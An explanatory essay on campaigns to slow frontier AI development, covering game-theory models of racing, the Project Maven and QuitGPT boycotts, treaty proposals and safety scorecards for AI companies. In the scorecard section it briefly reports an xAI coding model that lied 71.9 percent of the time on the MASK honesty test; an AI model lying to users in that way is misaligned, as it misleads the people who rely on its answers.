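# Shaming AI companies, persuading voters and negotiating treaties as ways to slow frontier AI

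## The three strategies and the problem of competing developers

Citizens, researchers and advocacy groups are campaigning to delay or halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and their successors. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do this work. Many campaigners fear that these companies will build superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Others care more about jobs, military uses or the data centers the industry needs. Campaigners also disagree about whom to pressure.

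Reputational pressure, which includes protests, boycotts, public grading and moral condemnation, aims to make an AI company or its staff change course without a legal order. Campaigners can drive away customers and recruits and damage the company's reputation. They usually win a voluntary public commitment, which the company can drop once the pressure fades because no law enforces it. The method works best on firms that have consumers to lose and operate under a free press, and a state-backed laboratory abroad has much less to fear from it.

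Other campaigners try to persuade voters and legislators to support binding rules. A law can impose fines, create liability for harm, require licenses or forbid certain training runs, and it applies even to companies that don't care about their reputations. It covers everyone who operates or sells in the jurisdiction, but few others. Its prospects depend on salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes, as distinct from what they tell pollsters about it.

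Each state that joins a treaty promises to restrain the developers on its own territory, and the members can agree on inspections and on penalties for cheating. No other instrument binds rival developers in several countries at once. But a treaty does not bind states that have not joined. Members can only put pressure on those states by withholding chips, imposing sanctions or, as a last resort, using force. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page by advocates of a treaty, concedes that some states might go ahead recklessly and concludes that a ban would need both monitoring and strict enforcement.

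### Slower, safer and more transparent

Many campaigns win something other than a slowdown. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), uses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith that helps distinguish the possible gains. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) A developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Development is safe as long as the range stays above the frontier. Safety research raises the range, and risk evaluation measures the distance between the two. Capability restraint holds the frontier back, and is the only one of the three activities that counts as slowing in the strict sense.

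A company that agrees to publish its test results before each release becomes more transparent, but it hasn't slowed down if its next model comes out on the same day it would have otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that risk evaluation loses much of its value when nobody can act on a bad result, since the developer then learns of a danger and carries on. Testing and publication can still slow development somewhat, because careful testing takes time and a published result may persuade a legislature to step in later.

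### A game between two developers

The main obstacle to slowing is a collective action problem, in which each developer may prefer that everyone slow down but still find it best to press ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small game to represent the case for racing, which they later argue against. Developers A and B each choose to pause or race, and each cell gives their payoffs.

| | B pauses | B races |
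|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. A should therefore race whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

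PauseAI, an international campaign group that began in 2023, bases its strategy on this reasoning. An earlier version of its *Theory of Change* states that "we do not expect any single company to pause", and says the same of single countries. The group's October 2024 proposal nonetheless urges individual countries to act at once, and PauseAI names the United States and California in particular. PauseAI can consistently hold that a country should pause while not expecting it to. But a campaign for a unilateral pause, in which one developer or country stops whatever the others do, asks A to accept the 0.

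A penalty that campaigners or governments attach to racing can be modeled as a number subtracted from a developer's payoff for racing. The original payoffs are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into them beyond their order, so the size of a penalty is meaningful only relative to the payoffs in the table.

If a campaign imposes a penalty of 1.5 on A alone, A would keep to a joint pause, because A would get 3 by pausing and 2.5 by racing if B paused. But B faces no penalty and races regardless, and against a racing B, A still gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by pausing. Both therefore race, so the campaign lowers A's payoff without slowing either developer.

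A campaign that stops one company can leave its rival better off. If A's penalty rises to 2.5 while B is racing, A gets minus 0.5 by racing and 0 by stopping, so it stops. B keeps racing, and its payoff rises from 2 to 4.

With a penalty of 1.5 on both developers, a developer that breaks a joint pause gets 2.5 instead of 3, so neither wants to break it. But a developer that expects the other to race still does better by racing, which gets it 0.5 instead of 0. Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether each developer believes the other will pause. If A puts the chance that B pauses at *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 0.5. A does better by pausing when *q* is above one half.

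If both developers face a penalty of 2.5 for racing, a developer whose rival pauses gets 1.5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, it gets minus 0.5 by racing and 0 by pausing. Pausing is better in either case, so neither developer has to trust the other. A penalty above 1 makes a joint pause stable, and a penalty above 2 makes pausing the best choice whatever the rival does. Between those values, pausing is the better choice only if the developer thinks the probability that its rival will pause is greater than 2 minus the penalty.

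Treaty negotiators therefore need to provide both verification and enforcement. Verification lets each party check that the others are keeping the agreement, which raises confidence. Enforcement, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, changes the payoffs for a party that cheats. Even the largest penalty depends on some verification, because parties cannot punish racing they have not detected.

A boycott of one company penalizes only A, as does a law in A's country when B works in another country. If A and B are both American companies, a U.S. law can penalize both, and a treaty can do the same across a border. A conditional pause, in which a developer promises to stop if every other major developer verifiably does the same, adds no penalty. It directly assures the developer that it won't stop alone and receive the payoff of 0, provided the checks catch cheating quickly.

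### What the game leaves out

In practice, there are more than two developers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts laboratories, technology companies, universities, states and open-source communities among the actors, but adds that grouping them does not show they all face the same payoffs. This matters for campaigners because a university group and a company with billions of dollars in data centers lose very different amounts by pausing, so a penalty large enough to stop one may not stop the other.

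The table also omits the danger that makes people want a pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes it. In each round of its game, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so no single round poses a dilemma. Over a whole race, two safe developers can each expect 59 points, while two unsafe ones can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk has not wiped out their gains. The safe pair does better once the chance of losing everything passes about 13 percent. Two developers who sincerely put that chance at 5 percent would see no collective action problem, because they would expect to earn less by both developing safely.

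Perceived danger has a similar effect in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two rival states. A leading state and a lagging one each choose to race toward superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, or to pause. If both think catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If both fear a rival's victory more, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, there is a region where both prefer a joint pause but each needs to trust the other, as with the 1.5 penalty on both sides. In another region, the leading state pauses and the lagging one races to take advantage, which resembles the heavy penalty on A alone. The paper concludes that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, but this holds only if its leaders come to see the risk as serious enough.

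The table also leaves out time. Its only options are *pause* and *race*, but a real developer can slow down a little, or stop for a few months and start again. *Pause For Thought* (2023), a survey of an online debate about pausing AI, describes a "surgical pause" in which a leader uses its lead to work on safety. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years and still finish first. But nobody may know how long the lead is, or when dangerous AI is close.

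The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, combine speed and time in a single model. Two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior that neither firm gains by leaving. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria. At high risk, only restraint is, even without government involvement. A firm in the lead then waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. This is the strongest theoretical support for the view that companies might slow down voluntarily, although the model assumes that both firms know the risk and agree about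 it.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and so the more it gains by cheating. Transparency may therefore make a later slowdown easier to sustain, even if it slows nothing today.

### Displacement

The effect of stopping one developer depends on displacement, meaning how much of its work moves to another company, place or country. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that displacement would be nearly total. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the laboratory down, the company would find a new head. If Google's owners gave up AI research, the researchers would go to other firms. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have bought,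 because Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, has more customers than it can supply. Yudkowsky contrasts this with coal, where blocking one power plant keeps that plant's carbon dioxide out of the air. He thinks closing 5 percent of AI research would delay the same outcome only slightly. He also condemns violence by individuals and says that, for the same reason, it could not achieve anything.

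A pause in some countries can also move work to others. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the debate that *Pause For Thought* covers, predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would take jobs with laboratories in countries that had not paused, some of them working remotely. Governments there would try to attract the investment. The survey adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one holds back the most careful developers and lets the rest catch up.

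These predictions are based on how the industry works, and actual displacement could be well short of total, because researchers take time to move and rivals take time to absorb them. Followers also rely on leaders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its own model on the outputs of a better one. If the leader stopped, a follower that depends on this would have less to copy, though how much less would have to be determined from evidence in each case.

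### Who favors which strategy

People worried about AI have long weighed shaming against lawmaking. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers whether they should treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. That might mean treating friends coldly, but lawfully, if they take jobs advancing AI. This was an early form of the moral stigma that some campaigners now promote. Or it might mean pushing for regulation, either because they trust regulators or because they hope clumsy rules would hold the industry back.

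Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI US (a separate organization from PauseAI), argued for appealing to the public in her 2023 essay for the pause debate, *The Case for AI Advocacy to the Public*. She wrote that people worried about AI had relied too heavily on quiet work inside companies and governments. *Pause For Thought* summarizes her argument as being that ordinary people already disliked AI and that a democracy gives them ways to act on that dislike. Elmore wanted a global and indefinite pause, with the burden on companies to prove their products safe. She expected public pressure to make a pause safer for politicians to support, and thought companies might tighten their own precautions to protect their image. Her main worry was partisanship, because if one polarizing politician took up the slogan, the other side might reject it overnight.

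The current version of PauseAI's *Theory of Change* proposes using protest and amateur lobbying to secure a treaty. It also proposes halting a key chip supplier as a quicker route. Nvidia designs the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them and the Dutch firm ASML supplies the machines that print them, so on this view a halt at any of the three would halt the whole industry. The approach is attractive because work cannot shift elsewhere when a supplier has no substitute. This applies less to Nvidia than to TSMC and ASML, because Google trains models on chips it designs itself.

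PauseAI's leaders give the fullest account of how the strategies might fit together. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes sort companies and states into those that have not noticed the danger, those that feel trapped in the race and those that are reckless. Information may persuade the unaware. The trapped need proof that others will stop too, and the reckless must be constrained, since no appeal will reach them. They agree that pausing alone is "no long-term answer". They see their own job as building a body of voters that politicians can count, and mostly leave briefing lawmakers and drafting policy to groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

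Yudkowsky, whose organization has published a draft treaty, holds that a ban must apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in any country could kill people in every country. Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, replies that no government will sign such a treaty until its members fear losing their seats. He notes that majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, yet federal law still forbids it. Kuperman was promoting a presidential candidacy and chose examples that suited his case, but they do show that majority support can fail to change the law for years. He does not dispute Yudkowsky's goal, only whether the treaty or the electoral pressure should come first.

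### Five questions for any campaign

Because the strategies aim at different people and win different things, comparing them takes the same five questions each time.

1. What did the campaigners demand? A halt to training, a limit on military use and a published safety report are different requests, and only the halt is directly about speed.
2. Who was bound? A promise binds one company, if it binds anyone, while a law covers a jurisdiction and a treaty covers its members.
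3. What changed? The test is conduct, such as a canceled contract or a delayed model, since a company can issue a warm statement and alter nothing.
4. How long did it last? A commitment that disappears when a competitor releases a better model has bought months at most.
5. Did the work move to a rival? This is the hardest to answer, because a competitor that grows after a campaign might have grown anyway. The clearest evidence is direct, as when another company signs the very contract that the first one gave up.

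## Project Maven and QuitGPT, two campaigns over military contracts

In 2018, Google employees got their company to give up a Pentagon contract. In 2026, customers boycotted OpenAI over a different Pentagon contract, and the company agreed to change some of the terms. Neither group asked for slower AI development, but the campaigns give some idea of what concessions staff and customers can win from an AI company, and how long those concessions last.

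### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage, partly to help select targets. Google worked on it through another contractor, ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google did this to conceal its role. Google executives played down the contract as worth $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

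In April 2018, employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to the Software Ethics Casebook. Nearly 4,000 employees signed the letter. About a dozen resigned in May, which Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than a thousand AI researchers supported the employees in an open letter.

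At the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract, according to a Reuters report in Firstpost, *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018). It then published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for use in weapons or in surveillance that breaches international norms. The employees had won most of what they asked for, although Google let the contract run out instead of canceling it.

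The Pentagon continued Maven after Google withdrew, though the withdrawal may have delayed the program and deprived it of some talent. The Pentagon had many other potential suppliers. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 100 companies had attended an industry event about the program in October 2017, and according to the researchers' open letter, Microsoft and Amazon already had similar contracts. Palantir, a data-analysis company, eventually supplied Maven's main software.

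Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025, the company removed it from the published principles.

### The boycott of OpenAI

QuitGPT began as a protest against political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million in 2025 to a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) supporting Donald Trump. The organizers also objected that ICE, the U.S. immigration enforcement agency, used a ChatGPT-based tool in recruitment, as Futurism reported.

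The campaign grew much larger after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Farrant (2026) reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's models and threatened to end a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Talks broke down on February 27, 2026. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put his company's models on the military's classified networks.

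The organizers set out their terms in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and the technology industry's super PACs, and OpenAI to refuse any use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They would end the boycott only once they had verified both changes. They also said they were not an anti-AI movement.

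QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants at the start of March, four million by June and later four and a half million. Not all of these participants canceled a subscription. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* quotes the campaign's explanation that the count combines website signatures, social media shares and app usage data. The organizers estimate that they directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. If that is right, and each person gave up a $20 monthly plan for a year, OpenAI would have lost about $48 million. By November 2026 its revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year, about a thousand times as much.

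Independent estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower, reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), confirm a sharp reaction in the first few days. On February 28, U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent from the day before, though the organizers put the rise at almost 600 percent. New U.S. downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 percent that day, while Claude's rose by 51 percent. On March 2, Claude had more U.S. downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

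But most ChatGPT users stayed. Lee found that the app had only 2 percent fewer daily U.S. users than the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

The effect on paid subscriptions is harder to isolate. Card payments by about 28 million Americans indicate that Claude's paying customers increased by roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The gains continued after a spike in March. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest growth to late January through February, which means much of it came before OpenAI's deal. EMARKETER also credits new products and viral marketing.

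YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used e-mailed receipts to track individual Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4 percent of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed to ChatGPT, compared with 72.5 percent of those who had also paid for Claude. Of the people who began with both, 24.7 percent kept only Claude and 5 percent kept only ChatGPT. Some of those who kept only Claude may have left ChatGPT in protest, but others may have preferred Claude.

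### What OpenAI conceded

Altman soon admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of U.S. citizens, as eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reported. The promise addressed one of QuitGPT's two objections to the deal, but not the one about autonomous weapons.

It is unclear how much protection the new terms give. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of it and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Customers also cannot take all the credit for the new terms, because OpenAI employees were protesting at the same time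 and at least one senior employee resigned.

QuitGPT may also have influenced donations. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, an industry super PAC that campaigns against candidates who favor stricter AI regulation. In the fall of 2026, Brockman reportedly decided not to pay the rest of the money. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributes his decision to an intense backlash but doesn't single out QuitGPT. Of everything OpenAI or its executives gave up, this bears most directly on the speed of AI development, because it left less money for defeating candidates who might regulate the industry. But the group had other wealthy backers and had already spent tens of millions of dollars.

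OpenAI's business kept growing for months after the boycott. ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in May, and the company's revenue rose by about 50 percent between the second and third quarters. On December 2, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Revenue stalled in the fall and ended November about 20 percent below the company's expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites the poor reception of a new model and stronger competition. The boycott is also an unlikely cause because the slowdown came more than half a year after the wave of uninstalls.

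### Why companies give up contracts

Both campaigns threatened a company with the loss of people it needed. Few engineers can build advanced AI, so even a dozen resignations are a warning that more could follow. Other campaigners have since asked AI staff to resign over the risk of human extinction. Customers are easier to replace than engineers, but they can also leave more easily. In *Quit ChatGPT* (The Guardian, 2026), the historian Rutger Bregman argued that the great boycotts succeeded because anyone could switch brands. When a user moves from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI loses revenue and its rival gains it.

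A contract is also a convenient target because the company can refuse it without changing the rest of its business, and outsiders can usually find out whether it did. Google, for example, gave up Project Maven and continued to develop AI.

Research on older boycotts suggests that bad publicity puts more pressure on companies than lost sales do. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examined 133 boycotts of publicly traded US companies between 1990 and 2005, using reports in five national newspapers. About a quarter won some concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). The target's share price fell by an average of 0.5 percent when the boycott began, and by a further 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. *A political mediation model of corporate response to social movement activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were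 most likely to concede when a boycott attracted heavy media attention, especially if their reputation and sales were already declining.

The success rate of one in four is probably too high for boycotts in general, because King left out any that the national press ignored. QuitGPT had plenty of coverage, so it counts as prominent by King's standard. However, OpenAI was not publicly traded, so it had no daily share price for bad news to push down, and QuitGPT's claim to have cut its market capitalization by $1.5 billion is hard to check. OpenAI did have reason to care about its image among investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

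These boycotts also rarely threatened a company's main business. The most common grievances were religious, followed by racial discrimination. Toyota, for example, pulled an advertisement that Jesse Jackson had condemned as racist and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses, but it kept selling the same cars. A frontier developer that stopped training new models would give up the product its future revenue depends on. King's results are therefore little evidence of whether a boycott could win a pause.

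Some concessions are mostly words. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies made more public claims of good conduct afterward. They interpret these claims as an attempt to dilute bad coverage. Google's AI principles were more than words, since the company became wary of defense projects for years. But no law enforced them, and Google could delete the pledge when it wanted to.

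### Who took the work

Almost immediately after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI made a deal that would effectively replace Anthropic on classified networks, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Elon Musk's xAI also signed, and Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A company offered such a contract now risked angering customers if it accepted and the government if it refused.

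Google's agreement allows the military to use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose". It says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock saw nothing in Google's deal equivalent to OpenAI's apparent guarantee on surveillance. QuitGPT had recommended Gemini as an alternative to ChatGPT in March. By May, anyone who followed that advice had switched to a company with a more permissive contract than OpenAI's.

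About a thousand Google employees eventually signed a letter against the deal, a quarter of the number who had opposed Maven. Management told staff that Google "proudly" worked with the military. One former employee who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had made organizing harder by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Many employees did not know about the contract. Google could also argue that it should sign because its competitors had already accepted the same terms and would do the work if it refused.

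### Whether switching developers slows anything

Customers who switch from OpenAI to Anthropic move money from one frontier developer to another. In the game between two developers, this is a penalty on A that B collects. Anthropic was already growing quickly for other reasons, mainly sales to businesses, and it raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Any extra subscriptions from the boycott would have helped pay for more AI development. Switching could slow the field only if the company that gained customers were willing to hold back and its rivals did not then overtake it.

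A boycott of a whole product avoids this problem, as when consumers gave up aerosol sprays in the 1970s. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) similarly proposes boycotting all generative AI until developers can make it reliable. Marcus expects critics to ask about China and answers that it is time to make a deal with the country, so even this broader boycott would also need an international agreement.

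Supporters of narrower campaigns can reply that such campaigns set norms. The Maven campaign helped force companies to justify military AI work to their own staff, and eight years later OpenAI still felt obliged to promise limits on surveillance. But Google then signed a contract with weaker limits and drew much less public criticism, which suggests that the norm depends on how much attention each deal receives.

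Campaigns also build organizations that people can use again. QuitGPT's organizers say they want to show other companies that customers can hurt them too. The group has organizers at several universities, and they say one supporter at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. In March 2026, QuitGPT members joined PauseAI and others in a San Francisco march of nearly 200 people for a conditional pause (Dada, 2026, *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*). King found that large, formal organizations attract more press coverage for their boycotts, so this groundwork could help later campaigns. Still, most of QuitGPT's supporters signed up to oppose Trump, surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it is uncertain how many would give up a chatbot they liked to slow AI down.

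## Scorecards and campaigns over broken safety promises

Some campaigners hold AI companies to public promises that the campaigners or a government obtained from them. They decide what would count as keeping a promise, grade the company against that standard and publicize any gap. A company that ignores an outsider's demands may still find it embarrassing to break its own promise.

The hardest part of grading is often deciding what counts as a broken promise, because companies tend to promise things in general terms. In 2023, for example, several told the White House they would empower their trust and safety teams, without saying what that involved. A grader has to turn such phrases into questions with definite answers, and the company can dispute each question.

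The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, specializes in this work. Its Watchtower site records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them, and it also tracks the pledges companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Gallagher describes a clear-cut case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

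In June 2025 the group and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", which used more than 200 sources to document broken safety promises, attempts to silence former employees and conflicts of interest on the board. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists what the two groups wanted, including that OpenAI keep its cap on investors' profits. That October, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the cap, although its nonprofit parent kept formal control.

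### Facial analysis, where naming worked

The best evidence that publicly naming companies can get them to change their products is several years old and concerns facial analysis. In February 2018, the Gender Shades audit reported that software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged the gender of people in photographs, especially darker-skinned women. The auditors had sent the companies the results privately in December 2017 before naming them in public.

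Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women. The first audit, in 2017, had not covered those two companies, so they may have been improving as well. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they released their updates, so it probably prompted at least some of the work.

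The named companies could also comply easily. They seem to have fixed much of the problem by training on more varied photographs, and their products became more accurate overall. Giving up a product is a bigger concession. IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020, and Amazon stopped police from using its software for at least a year, but only after mass protests for racial equality. Neither company earned much of its income from facial recognition.

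### Grades for frontier developers

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on eight promises that the first of these companies made in July 2023. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of them got zero.

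These scores measure only what companies disclosed. A company that guards its weights well may have good reasons not to describe how, and some of the promises made little sense for companies that mostly use other developers' models. But the White House had set up no way to check compliance, so for most signatories the public could not tell whether they had kept the promise on weights.

Repeated grading gives a better idea of whether companies respond. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build and test their models and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

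The index itself probably caused much of the rise. For the 2024 edition the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and every company they had also graded in 2023 published new information. The fall is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers made several questions stricter, and they added four companies that all finished in the bottom half. But some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing how much computation it used for training.

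Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, a ranking would push some weak performers to improve without giving the leaders a reason to do more. It doesn't get all the weak performers to improve, since xAI scored only 14.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, covers safety more broadly and says it wants to create "reputational pressure". Seven outside experts grade the companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table compares scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

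| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies graded in both editions improved slightly, though the indicators changed between editions and small differences may mean nothing. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns the danger of losing control of advanced AI.

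The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels, even while industry leaders were publicly calling for a pause. This change matters most for the speed of development, but the overall grades don't show it. Anthropic's score still rose by 0.02. With 37 indicators, a company can abandon its most demanding promise and offset the loss with higher marks on other indicators.

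Mistral complained that the index penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The article also points out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. His evidence was that five of the nine companies had filled it in, when at first hardly any were interested, but doing so takes little effort.

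### Google's late safety report

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was largely about what counts as "deployment". At the Seoul summit, Google and other companies had promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the testing.

On March 25, 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free but published no safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of Google's promises. A Google executive said the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow once the model was ready for full launch. Google published a short report 22 days after the release. On April 28, it added a 17-page account of its tests, which mentioned outside testers without naming them.

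That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, and the list later grew to 63. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who tests each model and when. They did not ask Google to withdraw or delay anything, though a strict timetable might delay a release by a few weeks.

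The campaigners had a stronger case on Google's promise to explain what part governments played than on its promise to assess risks before release. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* says Google broke only the spirit of the risk assessment promise, since the company said it had tested the model internally first. It says Google explicitly broke the promise about governments, because the company avoided the question when reporters asked.

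Google insisted that it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's statement that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the testers. Google named three private testers to TIME and admitted that the institute had received the model only after the public release. The campaign had therefore obtained an answer that Google had withheld in April, but the institute had received the model too late to warn anyone before the launch.

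Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing safety results alongside it in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes what outside testers found but mostly doesn't name them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the prompt report but found the anonymity disappointing. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three private testers as before. The letter may have contributed to these improvements, but new rules in Europe and California were also pushing companies to report.

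The improvement was soon in doubt. In February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning, and the new version scored 84.6 percent on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about safety tests, Google said its evaluation of the older model applied to the upgrade. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

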